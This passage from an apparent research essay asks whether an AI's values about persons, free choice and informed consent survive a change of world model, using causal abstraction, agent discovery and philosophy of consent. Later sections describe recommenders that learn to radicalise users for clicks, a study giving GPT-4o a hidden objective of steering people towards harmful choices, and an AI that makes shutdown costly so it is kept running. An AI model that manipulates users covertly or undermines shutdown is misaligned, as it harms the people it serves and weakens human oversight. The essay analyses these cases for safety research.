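They also require the match to hold whatever the probabilities of the hidden causes are. A model that merges Nora and Paul could predict that half of all signers would refuse if the drug worked with probability 0.2, which is correct in a clinic where half of the patients are like Nora but wrong in one where 90% are. Beckers and Halpern prove that a match that holds for all probabilities requires a translation that works case by case. Nora and Paul respond differently to the same intervention, so they can't have the same translation.

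Jørgensen and colleagues extend the requirement to mechanism interventions, which we need to find agents. Several new variables may together correspond to one old variable, and their mechanisms together correspond to its mechanism. If a mechanism intervention has a translation, the two must give the same probabilities for what happens. In the strong version, every setting of the old mechanisms also has a counterpart in the new model.

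### Why this preserves terminal edges

If a change of world model meets this requirement, the AI can find the old agents again. The argument has five steps:

1. In the old model, whether $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ is a terminal edge depends only on the results of interventions. We change $\tilde W$ under various conditions, some of which disconnect $W$ or $V$ from its effects, and check whether $\tilde V$ responds.
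2. Each of these interventions has at least one counterpart in the new model.
3. We carry out the counterpart in the new model and translate the result with $\tau$. This gives the same probabilities as the original intervention in the old model.
4. So $\tilde V$ responds in the translated results exactly when it responded in the old model. No terminal edge disappears, and none appears that wasn't there before.
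5. Algorithm 2 uses only the object-level arrows and the terminal edges, so it returns the same decisions, utilities and agents.

Steps 1 to 4 don't require anyone to be rational. Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithm 1 finds the correct mechanised causal graph for any mechanised model in which the experimenters can disconnect every variable from its causes. They need assumptions about rationality only to show that the resulting agents are the true ones.

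Step 3 has a gap because Algorithm 1 compares decision rules, while Jørgensen and colleagues' requirement covers only object-level events such as actions. The argument works if any two different decision rules lead to different actions under some permitted intervention. For example, a mouse's rule for what to do when it smells cheese on the left shows up in its actions only if somebody makes it smell cheese there.

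### Which interventions correspond?

The argument depends heavily on matching interventions correctly. Suppose the old model has an intervention "the drug works with probability 0.2", and the new model describes molecules and leaflets. The new model has at least two ways to carry out the old intervention. Somebody could change the molecule and print an accurate leaflet, in which case Nora refuses, or change the molecule and keep the old leaflet, in which case she signs. This is the cholesterol problem again, since one old intervention covers two new ones with different effects. The translation has to distinguish changes people know about from changes they don't.

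It may be possible to learn which interventions in two models correspond. In their voting simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in a country's preferences, choosing the translation that made the two models agree best. The translation was most accurate under a system that charges voters for the costs they impose on others, where its error was 95% lower than if it had predicted no change. But they had to assume in advance which of a country's parameters the changes affected.

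An AI could extend de Blanc's method in the same way, by choosing $\phi$ so that the two models also agree about changes to mechanisms, including changes the AI can't make itself. The AI would have to know what both models predict about such changes. A new model that has learned only from passive observation may have no reliable predictions about them.

An exact match also requires the old model to have been right. In de Blanc's corridor, three steps from the left end reach the goal in the old model but not in the new one, so no translation can make the two agree exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) develops a version of the requirement that allows for errors. These errors matter for terminal edges, because one of their conditions is that a response disappears completely. If the translation can be wrong by up to 0.01 about any probability, it can be wrong by up to 0.02 about the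 difference between two, so a decision rule that doesn't respond may seem to respond slightly. If we ignore differences of up to 0.02, we draw the right conclusions as long as every real response is larger than 0.04. The mouse's switch from always going right to always going left is easily large enough, but a small change in how often a person refuses might not be.

### More agents than before

Even a perfect match guarantees only that the AI can find the old agents among the old variables. The new model may contain other agents. Suppose the AI learns that Nora never reads the forms, but her brother does, and she signs if and only if he approves. If the drug worked with probability 0.2, he would advise against it and she would refuse.

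The old model's predictions about Nora were all correct, and the translation can still meet the requirement if it treats her brother's advice and her signature together as the old variable "signature". If we run the discovery algorithm on the translated results, it identifies Nora's signature as a decision made for the sake of the drug's effects. But if we run it on the new model's own variables, it identifies the brother's advice as the decision. It classifies Nora's signature as a chance event because her rule is always to do what he says, so the rule has no incoming arrows.

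The actor-critic system is likewise one agent in a simple model and two in a more detailed one. But here the AI's utility function was about Nora. The translation keeps the value of her signature at 1, although somebody else makes the decision in the new model. The requirement doesn't determine whether the AI should go on valuing the signature.

### Mechanisms with no counterpart

An old intervention may also have no counterpart in the new model. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 black and white pixels, and a simpler model with two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share 2,500 pixels, so if the whole upper half is black, the left half must contain at least 2,500 black pixels. Setting one number can therefore restrict the other.

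The same could happen with a decision and its effects. An old model might treat Nora's decision and the movement of her hand as separate variables, and a new model might describe them as overlapping parts of one process in her nervous system. It may then be impossible to disconnect the decision from the movement, as one of the conditions for a terminal edge requires. If so, step 2 of the argument fails and the AI can't repeat the old test.

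The opposite case, in which a new intervention has no old counterpart, is usually less serious. For example, Beckers and Halpern consider a model of a falling object with variables for mass, velocity and height, and a simpler model with variables only for its kinetic and potential energy. Doubling the mass alone doubles both energies, but how much each one rises depends on the velocity and height, so the change doesn't correspond to any single intervention on the energies. The two models still match if we consider only interventions that set mass, velocity and height together. Similarly, an AI can leave out new interventions without old counterparts as long as enough others remain to repeat every old test.

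Sometimes an old mechanism has no counterpart in the new model because it never existed. Suppose people in a valley believe that a river spirit floods their fields when they neglect their offerings. Their model contains an agent whose decision rule responds to what people give it. In a better model, rainfall in the mountains causes the floods, and offerings make no difference. The two models give different predictions for what would happen if the offerings stopped, so no translation between them can preserve the spirit's response. An AI whose goal was to please the spirit should presumably give up that goal. But the AI can't tell from a failed translation alone whether the old agent was imaginary, like the spirit, or whether the new model leaves out a real agent.

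## Do values about persons and choice survive?

Suppose the translation between the two world models succeeds, so the AI finds Nora again, along with everybody else. This matters a lot to someone who values persons and their choices. The decision to sign the form still belongs to somebody. The AI can still work out what Nora signed it for and predict that people like her would refuse if the drug worked with probability 0.2.

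The AI may know less about what a patient would have done on a particular occasion. Nora is perfectly consistent, so if she signed yesterday, she would have refused the worse drug. Suppose another patient, Omar, signs 70% of the time for the better drug, which works with probability 0.8, and 40% of the time for the worse one, which works with probability 0.2. If he would sign for the better drug whenever he would sign for the worse one, then he would have refused the worse drug on $0.3/0.7$, or about 43%, of the occasions when he signed for the better one. If the occasions on which he would sign for each drug overlap as little as possible, the figure is $0.6/0.7$, or about 86%. Two world models can differ on this figure and still agree about every intervention, as the two models of the lamp did. A translation that keeps every agent can therefore still change what the AI believes Omar would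 have done.

### Could she have refused?

Someone who values choice may also care whether Nora could have refused the drug she took. Suppose the new world model describes everything in terms of deterministic physics, so the complete state of the world at one time allows only one future. It then seems that nobody could ever have done anything else, and that an AI that valued only signatures from people who could have refused would value none of them.

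In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, the philosopher Christian List (2012) argues that this doesn't follow. He uses *agential state* to mean the state of a person and their surroundings as a theory of human agency describes it. Many physical states correspond to the same agential state.

For example, say that Nora has read the leaflet and is thinking it over, and that exactly four physical states fit this description. The laws of physics lead from three of them to a signature and from the fourth to a refusal. Each physical state has one future, but the agential state has two. To put this formally, let $\sigma$ be the map from physical to agential states, let $h$ be the actual history of the world, and let $h_t$ be the part of it up to time $t$. At time $t$, Nora can refuse if she does refuse in some physically possible history $h'$ with

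$$\sigma(h'_t) = \sigma(h_t).$$

Determinism implies that if $h'_t = h_t$, the two histories also agree at all later times. But the equation above is a weaker condition. Two histories can differ physically from the start, look the same under $\sigma$ until time $t$, and then diverge.

List argues that we should use agential states to decide what Nora can do because our best guide to what exists in any domain is the best science of that domain. For human behaviour, this is some version of decision theory or game theory, and these theories assume that people have several options. Adding or removing an option can change the predicted behaviour, even if nobody ever takes that option. Ordinary language also fits this view, since "Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar" normally means that his capacities as an agent allowed it, not that the entire physical history of the world did.

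Like de Blanc's translation, the map $\sigma$ takes detailed states to the older, coarser ones. So an AI with a good translation has what it needs to work out whether Nora could have refused. To do so, it has to consider all the physical histories that translate into the same past, even if it knows which one actually happened.

List accepts that his view would fail if physical determinism made it impossible for people to do otherwise at the level of agents. Gebharter (2019) uses a simple probabilistic model, built on assumptions to which List's approach is committed, to argue that it does. In the example of Nora, the disagreement is about what we hold fixed. She might refuse given that she is thinking it over, but the probability of refusal is zero given that she is in one of the first three physical states. A critic can reply that describing her state more vaguely doesn't give her a new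 ability.

Vagueness alone isn't enough to give something the ability to do otherwise. An automatic door that opens for people and not for dogs could "do otherwise" in a model that records only that something approached. List can answer that our best theory of doors doesn't treat them as choosing between options, but this makes his argument depend on which theories we need. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he calls it an indispensability argument. People can't predict one another from physics, so they can't do without psychology. An AI might be able to predict people from physics. List thinks explaining psychology in physical terms wouldn't by itself remove the ability to do otherwise, though he allows that a physical theory might remove it if it led us to stop using psychological descriptions. An AI that no longer needs such descriptions to make predictions would need another reason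 to keep them, such as valuing what they describe.

Even with those descriptions, discovering an agent doesn't establish that it has this ability. List rejects the traditional idea that "she could have refused" means "she would have refused if she had tried", because this conditional could be true of someone whose deep obsession might make them incapable of trying. The experiments on Nora also establish only a conditional, about what she would do if the drug were worse. She always signs for the good drug. If her psychological state made any other outcome impossible, then by List's standard she couldn't have refused it, even if she would readily have refused a worse one.

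List could point out that a theory can predict that people will take the option they prefer without implying that the others are impossible. But a mechanised causal graph doesn't distinguish between an option that someone won't take and one that they can't. The variable for the mouse's decision has the values "left" and "right", and so does the variable for the clockwork mouse, which can't go left.

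### Responding to reasons

Some philosophers think that what matters about choice doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) argue that a person controls an action if it comes from the person's own *reasons-responsive* mechanism. In the developed version of their account, a mechanism is reasons-responsive if it recognises reasons in a regular pattern, including some moral reasons, and if in at least one possible situation it would lead the person to act differently because there was good reason to. The mechanism is the person's own if they have come to see themselves as responsible for what it produces.

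This is the closest relative in moral philosophy of the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, since both depend on what would happen if circumstances were different. They differ in the details:

| | Adaptation test | Reasons-responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | What the action leads to | The reasons for and against the action |
| What stays fixed | All other mechanisms in the model | The kind of process that led to the action |
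| What has to change | The decision rule | The action |
| How often | In at least one case | Recognition regularly, action in at least one case |
| Moral reasons | Not required | The person must recognise some |
| Ownership | Depends on where the modeller draws the boundary | The person must have taken responsibility |

Fischer and Ravizza use "mechanism" to mean Nora's ordinary deliberation, which stays the same while the reasons vary, whereas Kenton and colleagues use it to mean her decision rule, which has to change. The two uses are compatible, because her deliberation changes her rule when she learns that the drug is worse. A thermostat also has a fixed process that produces different actions in different circumstances, but it doesn't recognise a cold room as a reason for anything.

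Both tests are easy to pass because they require only one case. Suppose Paul signs every form except those that state in capital letters that the drug is certain to kill him. If the experimenters try such a drug, Algorithm 1 draws an arrow into his decision rule, just as it does for Nora. His one refusal also shows that he sometimes acts on a reason. But if he doesn't see a 90% risk of death as a reason to refuse, he doesn't recognise reasons in a regular pattern, so he fails Fischer and Ravizza's test.

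Moral reasons are harder to find by experiment, because a person can recognise one without ever acting on it. One driver may know that it is wrong to park in a space for disabled drivers and always do it anyway, while another parks there just as often with no idea that it is wrong. If the model includes only where they park, both drivers have the same graph. To tell them apart, we would need a variable for what they recognise, such as their honest answer when asked whether parking there is wrong. A translation that preserves only the graph of their parking decisions could therefore merge a driver who understands that others have claims on them with one who doesn't.

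### Agents that aren't persons

A firm that adjusts its prices passes the adaptation test, and so does a thermostat together with its designers. Neither is a person, although the designers are. If an AI's utility function added 1 for every agent that is free to make its own decisions, the AI could greatly increase its utility by registering a thousand companies with automatic pricing. The translation from the old model would still be correct, because firms were agents there too.

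Requiring the ability to do otherwise, as List does, doesn't fix this. He notes that sufficiently complex animals may have free will in his thin sense, and game theorists routinely model firms as having several options. Reasons-responsiveness is more demanding, but a firm's managers can recognise reasons, including moral ones, on its behalf and change what the firm does.

Some persons also don't adapt. A sleeping patient doesn't respond if the drug gets worse, and an infant can't respond to what is written on a form. Kenton and colleagues say that humans would usually adapt "if suitably informed", but nobody can inform these two at the time. Waiting until the patient wakes and the infant can read may help in these cases, but a man who dies in his sleep never adapts to anything that changed after he fell asleep, and he was still a person when he died.

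We could instead include an intervention that wakes him and count him as an agent because he would then adapt. But we would have to limit the changes we may make, since otherwise we could also count the thermostat as an agent by fitting it with a computer that learns what the heater does. Waking the man seems to let him use an ability he already has, whereas the computer would give the thermostat a new one. The mechanised causal graph of the sleeping man doesn't contain this distinction, so somebody who values persons has to supply it.

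### What would have to be added

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) proposes that persons differ from other creatures in caring about their own desires. He compares two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win, but the craving is too strong. The other may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which wins. Frankfurt calls the second a *wanton*. A wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants, but he lacks a *second-order volition*, which is a desire that some particular desire should move him to act.

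This condition excludes the mouse, but it also excludes infants, because Frankfurt classifies young children as wantons along with all non-human animals. It may also let some firms back in, since a board can adopt rules to stop its own firm from chasing short-term profits.

A causal graph can reflect a second-order volition if it includes a decision that depends on it. If the unwilling addict and the wanton both take the drug whatever happens, a graph with only that decision is the same for each. Suppose they can also join a treatment programme that makes the desire to abstain win with probability 0.6. The unwilling addict values this outcome at 1, and the effort of joining subtracts 0.2 for either man. Joining is worth $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$ to the unwilling addict, so he joins. If the programme worked with probability 0.1, joining would be worth −0.1 and he would stay away. The wanton sees nothing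 to gain and never joins. Only the unwilling addict's graph therefore has an arrow from the programme's effectiveness to his rule for joining.

However, a wanton who wanted to live longer might join for his health. To find out whether the unwilling addict cares about his ruling desire for its own sake, the method disconnects that desire from everything it directly affects, including whether he takes the drug. Without that link, no desire can move him to abstain, so he has no reason to join, and the method would classify the desire as only a means. If the experimenters break only the link between the drug and his health, they can rule out health as his motive, but they still can't tell whether he wants to be moved by the desire to abstain or simply wants to abstain. A causal graph can therefore represent someone's efforts to change their own desires more easily than the attitude behind those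 efforts.

Many people would say that a firm lacks experience, since it doesn't feel anything. Adding experience to the criteria would also include infants again, and perhaps sleepers when they dream. Whether a causal graph could represent experience depends on what experience is. If the right internal organisation is enough for it, a sufficiently detailed graph of a brain would include what matters, though a graph with one variable for Nora's decision and one for the drug's effects would not. But if two patients could respond identically to every intervention while only one felt pain, a new model could merge them as one merged Nora and Paul, and unlike in that case, no experiment could separate them again.

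### How many persons are there?

Some values, such as giving everyone an equal share, depend on the number of persons. Suppose two parents each decide how to help their sick child, and the model gives them a single shared goal, the child's health. Algorithm 2 treats the parents as one agent, as it did with the human and the robot in the assistance game. A neighbour with separate goals is a second agent. If an AI divides £900 equally among the three adults, the parents get £600 between them, but they get only £450 if it divides the money equally among agents.

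The opposite mistake can also happen. A person would count as two agents if their decisions at work had no effect on what they want at home, and vice versa, just as the firm that sells umbrellas and ice cream does.

Miscounting agents affects trade-offs as well as equal shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) notes that many people think it acceptable to maximise the good within a single life but wrong to do so across lives. If a treatment lowers the mother's wellbeing by 3 units this year and raises it by 5 next year, she may reasonably accept it. If it lowers her wellbeing by 3 and raises the father's by 5, the sum is the same, but many people would object to imposing it on her. An AI that treats the parents as one agent would not distinguish between the two cases.

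A perfect translation preserves these groupings, and so the number of agents, but that wasn't the number of persons even in the old world model. To preserve the number of persons, the AI's values would have to refer to something else, such as separate bodies or separate streams of memory, and the new world model would have to contain that too. Even then, the right count may depend on the purpose. If somebody made a thousand copies of themselves with identical goals, it might be fair to give the copies one vote in total, but it would be wrong to count them as one victim if they were all in a burning building.

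### Which values are stable?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo worries more generally that few human values will fit naturally into a much more sophisticated ontology. One of his examples is an aversion to betting. Someone who understands reasoning under uncertainty well can think of every action as a kind of bet, which makes it hard to keep valuing "not betting". Ngo thinks human values began as rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which were proxies for reproductive success. People can decide to value such things for their own sake, but the concepts are messy and tend not to hold up once we understand them deeply.

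Readers disagreed about whether this threatens values or only beliefs. One replied that when people learned that humans consist of atoms and have no immortal souls, they found the same people in the new ontology and went on caring about them. This reader suggested that real values are, by definition, the ones that survive such changes. If a child looks forward to a cake and then learns that nobody baked one, the child's values haven't changed.

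Others thought the comparison with the cake was too easy. For some religious people, God's will makes things good, so losing God changes the standard as well as the facts. One reader imagined a robot that values only pleasant experiences and learns that experience is impossible in its universe. The first reader answered that the robot's values would be intact but its universe would be worthless. Another objection was that medieval people who believed in souls never accepted the new concept of a human, but were replaced by later people with different concepts. A committed believer might not regard a future self without faith as a legitimate heir.

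The case of atoms and souls is encouraging because people could still recognise one another by their faces, behaviour and memories while their theory of what a person is changed. An AI that has kept only the pattern of adaptation has less to recognise a person by. If it learns that Nora's brother makes her decisions, it may transfer its concern to him, although someone who cares about Nora would still care about her.

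Betting is a closer comparison to choice. A broad category can contain a narrower one that is worth caring about. One of Ngo's readers objected that buying groceries is still very different from betting, because the risk is low and the reward moderate. Once we include designers, training and evolution, a great many things count as agents, so "respect the choices of agents" may seem as hard to follow as "never bet". Persons could still be a narrower category of agents worth caring about, provided the AI's world model still represents whatever sets them apart.

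Another reader questioned whether an AI should use its best predictive model to settle this. The reader argued that happiness is a legitimate part of useful models of human beings, and that people can reasonably want others to keep using models that include it. The same could be said of being a person who chooses. On this view, if a new world model doesn't include persons, an AI has a reason not to rely on it alone when deciding how to treat them.

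An AI's values could also change without its utility ever becoming undefined. Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how an agent may come to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. An AI that begins by valuing the choices of persons might come to see those choices as examples of adaptation to consequences, and then value adaptation wherever it occurs. It would still value Nora's decision, but it might value a pricing program's decision just as much.

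## Does consent survive?

Giving a competent adult a drug against her will is normally a serious wrong, even if the drug is good for her. If she consents, it is ordinary medicine. So an AI that cares about consent has to know whether Nora's signature gives anybody permission, not only that she is a person who decided to sign.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid if the person has the capacity to decide, is sufficiently informed and acts voluntarily. The encyclopedia's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes capacity as the ability to make the decision at hand. As for information, *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a person must understand what she is authorising.

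Something also has to count as consenting. Philosophers have described this as a state of mind or as an outward act, and medicine seems to require at least some outward sign, though it can be very slight. By convention, a patient who silently holds out an arm to a nurse with a needle has agreed.

A causal model looks well suited to most of these conditions. Someone who understands a decision and makes it freely would usually decide differently if the consequences were different, and Kenton and colleagues test for this.

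### Four people who sign

Take the earlier drug, which is worth 1 if it works and has side effects that cost 0.5. Four people sign a form agreeing to take it:

- Nora reads an accurate leaflet, which gives a probability of 0.8 that the drug works. Taking it is worth 0.3 to her.
- Ivan reads the same leaflet, but his doctor has lied. The drug he will get works with probability 0.2, so it is really worth −0.3.
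- Tess knows that her drug works with probability 0.2. Her doctor has threatened to spread a rumour that would cost her 0.4 if she refuses, so she signs to avoid something worse.
- Paul signs out of habit, as he signs every form.

On most accounts, Nora's consent is valid, while Ivan's and Tess's is not. Paul's is harder to judge.

Let $e$ be the probability stated in the leaflet, and $t$ the loss from refusing. Nora, Ivan and Tess each adopt the rule "sign" if $e - 0.5 > -t$ and "refuse" otherwise. The table shows which changes affect their rules.

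| | Drug changes and the leaflet is accurate | Drug changes but the leaflet doesn't | Cost of refusing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ivan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tess | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paul | No | No | No |

Tess adapts as well as Nora does. If the penalty from the rumour were only 0.2, she would refuse. She would also refuse if the drug worked with probability 0.05, because taking it would then leave her 0.45 worse off. Nobody has threatened Nora, but she would give in to the same threat. Algorithm 1 tries every combination of settings, so it draws an arrow from the penalty to her rule too. Ivan would refuse if the leaflet were accurate. All three graphs therefore have the same arrows, and Algorithm 2 labels all three signatures as decisions.

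The graphs match because an arrow records only that a rule would respond to some change. Consent depends on the circumstances when the person signed, such as whether the leaflet was accurate and what the person would have lost by refusing. A mechanised causal model can contain these facts as the settings of its mechanisms, but Algorithm 2 discards the mechanisms.

To test whether Ivan responds to a worse drug, the experimenters have to tell him about it, which ends the deception.

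If a new world model merged the drug's effectiveness with what the leaflet states, it would lose the difference between Nora and Ivan. But even a model that keeps effectiveness and the leaflet separate doesn't determine which missing facts matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three legal standards for what a doctor must disclose: what professionals usually disclose, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know. Only the last resembles a causal test, since we could tell the patient the fact and see whether they change their mind.

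Paul's rule has no incoming arrows, so Algorithm 2 labels his signature a chance event. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish "autonomous authorization" from "effective consent", which is consent that satisfies an institution's rules. Paul's signature may be only effective consent. However, some philosophers think that a fair opportunity to understand and decide is enough, even if the patient doesn't use it. Paul may also have concluded years ago that his doctor was trustworthy. If so, he might stop signing after a few years of bad treatment, and an experiment that lasted that long would reveal an arrow.

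Refusing requires even less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses a safe and beneficial operation because of a simple misunderstanding, when there is no time to correct it. Doctors still may not strap him to the bed and operate. If Paul refused every operation out of habit, his refusal would presumably count too. An AI that respected only what Algorithm 2 labels as decisions would ignore it.

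### Adding whoever made the threat

Tess's graph contains a penalty but not its source. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* distinguishes accounts of coercion that focus on the coerced person's situation from those that focus on the coercer. A larger graph could include both the situation and the coercer.

Suppose Tess's doctor wants her signature and threatens her only because she gives in to threats. Each one's decision rule then responds to the other's. This distinguishes a threat from bad luck. If a storm made refusing bad for her, the storm wouldn't respond to how she reacts to storms. Kiener, in *Coercion*, notes that almost all theorists think coercion requires a person or group, not just circumstances.

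A larger graph can also help distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Ivan's doctor chose the number in the leaflet for its effect on patients. If the number were instead the best estimate available early in the research, Ivan would be just as wrong about the drug, but bioethicists generally accept that such ignorance is compatible with informed consent. A doctor can also undermine consent without meaning to deceive, for example by explaining a treatment in obscure Latin just to impress the patient.

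It is harder to distinguish a threat from an offer. Suppose a researcher, instead of threatening Tess, offers her a payment worth 0.4 to take the drug:

| | Tess signs | Tess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's threat | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Researcher's offer | 0.1 | 0 |

Signing is better for Tess by 0.1 in both cases, so she follows the same rule. The researcher also chooses the payment because it gets signatures, so the arrows between the two decision rules are the same as before. The cases differ because Tess would have got 0 without either proposal, so the threat makes her worse off and the offer makes her better off. An experimenter could discover this by removing the proposal.

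Kiener calls this point of comparison the *baseline* and discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick in which removing the proposal gives a doubtful answer. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he won't beat him tomorrow if, and only if, the slave does a certain thing. Without the proposal, the beating would still happen, so the proposal seems to be an offer. But morality requires the owner not to beat the slave, or even own him, and compared with that, the proposal is a threat. A causal model can predict what happens under both baselines, but it doesn't determine which one to use. Nozick used the one the recipient prefers, and others have criticised him for this.

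Another difficulty is that agent discovery assumes people respond as well as possible even in situations that never arise. Suppose that once Tess had refused the drug, spreading the rumour would leave her doctor 0.1 worse off. He would then never spread it, and Tess would know this and refuse. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) presents the ability to rule out such non-credible threats as an advantage of this approach to games. But people do give in to threats that the other person would lose by carrying out, because that person may be vindictive or want a reputation for keeping their word. Unless the model includes such motives, it will wrongly predict that Tess refuses.

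### A recommender that learns what changes people

Ivan's doctor changed what he believed about a drug. A system can also change a person's opinions before asking them to agree to anything. The recommender that chooses posts by predicted clicks is an example. Its graph has five variables:

- $H_1$ is the user's opinion at the start.
- $M$ is the system's model of that opinion.
- $D$ is the post that the system shows.
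- $H_2$ is the user's opinion after seeing the post.
- $U$ is the number of clicks that the system predicts, using $M$.

Some researchers worry that recommenders push people towards extreme views, because such people are more predictable and therefore easier to get clicks from. In 2021 Everitt and others proposed preventing this by rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones.

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can gain utility by influencing that variable. This requires a path in the graph from the decision to the utility through that variable. In the recommender's game graph, the post affects both $H_2$ and $U$, but no arrow leads out of $H_2$. So according to the graph, the system cannot gain utility by changing the user's opinion.

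That conclusion can fail if the developers fit the predictions to past clicks, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there are calm posts and angry posts. Calm posts don't change anyone's opinion, and users click on them with probability 0.6. Angry posts make a fraction $h$ of users more extreme. These users click with probability 0.9, and the others with probability 0.5. The click rate for angry posts is therefore

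$$0.9h + 0.5(1-h) = 0.5 + 0.4h.$$

If $h = 0.5$, the system predicts a click rate of 0.7 for angry posts and shows those. Suppose people then become harder to influence, so that $h$ falls to 0.1. Once the developers update the system with new data, the predicted rate for angry posts is 0.54 and the system switches to calm ones. With updated predictions, it shows angry posts only if $h$ is above 0.25.

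The mechanised causal graph shows this as a path,

$$\tilde H_2 \to \tilde U \to \tilde D,$$

which is why Kenton and colleagues regard the influence as goal-directed.

The developers could instead predict how users would click if posts never changed their opinions. The predictions would then be 0.5 for angry posts and 0.6 for calm ones, whatever $h$ is, so the system would always show calm posts.

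Even when its predictions are fitted to past clicks, the system gains nothing from changing a particular user's mind. If one user were immune to angry posts, the prediction for that user would stay the same, and the system would keep showing them angry posts. The system adapts when developers refit the predictions to data from many users. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) distinguishes instrumental control incentives from *impact incentives*, which also cover influence that is only a side effect. The change in a user's opinion looks like a side effect within a single round, but over many rounds the system shows angry posts partly because they change opinions.

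### From influence to manipulation

The path from $\tilde H_2$ to $\tilde D$ doesn't by itself establish manipulation, since a good teacher also adapts to what changes pupils' minds. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

An incentive is weak evidence, because a system may never learn to act on it. To test for intent, Carroll and colleagues suggest the procedure of Kenton and colleagues. If a system adapts to maintain or increase its influence on a person, that influence seems to be part of a plan. The recommender that stops showing angry posts when they no longer work provides some evidence of this kind. The evidence would be stronger if the recommender switched to flattering posts that changed just as many opinions.

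Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware of this is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system or agree with whatever the question suggests. One could instead tell some users how the system chooses posts and check whether its influence on them shrinks. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective. It similarly uses shifts in people's beliefs to evaluate an interface that reveals manipulative tactics during a conversation.

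In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), the experimenters gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, a hidden objective of steering participants towards a harmful option, along with information about each participant's personality. A second version also received a list of established manipulation strategies. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, the agents could steer people towards harmful choices even without instructions about which tactics to use. Experiments on mechanisms are more useful for the recommender than for these agents, whose objective was already known, because nobody wrote down a goal of changing opinions for the recommender.

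Judging harm requires a baseline, just as distinguishing threats from offers does. On one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. With the simplest baseline, the user's original state of mind, every change would count as harm, including learning something from the news. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate how people would have changed without the recommender.

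Carey and colleagues compare two remedies. *Impact measures* penalise the system if people's preferences differ from what they would have been after seeing safe content. *Path-specific objectives* score the system by what people would have approved of if they had those safe preferences, so it has no reason to change their real ones. Both require someone to decide which content is safe.

Manipulation can also undermine consent given much later. Suppose a recommender has gradually persuaded somebody that their own pain doesn't matter, and they then agree to a painful and pointless treatment. They may understand the treatment fully and adapt to every change in the terms. *Consent and the formation of preferences* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2026) considers cases in which a person's preferences are genuine but the history of those preferences makes consent less than fully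 effective. Outside influence alone can't have this effect, since it shapes nearly all preferences. According to the post, it is natural to look for strong social pressure that arises from injustice, but difficult to explain why all of these features should matter. Two people could therefore have identical graphs today and differ in whether their consent counts.

These tests also assume that the world model has separate variables for a person's beliefs, their preferences and the AI system. Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI system may not make these distinctions. If a new world model described a user and a recommender as a single process, it might predict the user's clicks perfectly and still have no variable for how one affects the other.

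### Keeping a human in control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, approach the problem from the other direction. Instead of defining manipulation, they define what it takes for a person to stay in control of an AI system. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might influence whether a user asks it to stop or carry on after the user has asked. They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

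- *Obedience*: it always shuts down if the human asks, $P(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$, where $H=0$ is the request and $S=0$ means that the system has shut down.
- *Vigilance*: it ensures that the human asks whenever letting it continue would be worse in expectation than shutting it down.
- *Caution*: shutting it down never leaves the human with negative expected utility, $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$, where 0 is a neutral level.

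They prove that such a system has non-negative expected utility for the human.

Suppose letting an AI continue is worth −0.3 to its user, but the AI has arranged things so that shutting it down would be worth −0.4. The user fully understands this and lets it continue. The first two conditions hold because the user is vigilant and the AI would obey a request to stop. The third fails because −0.4 is below the neutral level. As with Tess, we can't detect the problem just by examining how well the user decides. The definition excludes such cases by requiring that refusal leave the person no worse off than a fixed baseline.

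Carey and Everitt also ask what would happen if the human's values changed. They compare two chatbots that both stop whenever the user would be better off if they did. One obeys the user without manipulating them. The other manipulates the user, works out what they really value, and does the opposite of what they ask. If the user comes to want only to be obeyed, the obedient chatbot still serves them well, but the other has an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. Carey and Everitt prove that a system avoids such failures under every change of values that doesn't undermine vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

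This is much closer to respecting someone's choices than a test for whether the person adapts, but it isn't consent. An AI could meet all three conditions and still manipulate someone's mood, preferences or other instructions, if it also did enough good. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

The definitions compare as follows:

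| Approach | What it looks for | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental control incentive | Whether the system can gain by influencing a person | Which influences are objectionable |
| Kenton and colleagues | Whether the system adapts to how people can be influenced | Which influences are objectionable |
| Carroll and colleagues | Incentives, intent, covertness and harm | The baseline for harm |
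| Carey and Everitt | Obedience, vigilance and caution | The human's true utility and its neutral level |

The last row has a serious practical problem, because both vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the human. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that developers who knew exactly what that was could build a system to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan before the human decides, or preferring actions with small or reversible effects.

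### Wrongful threats and the authority to permit

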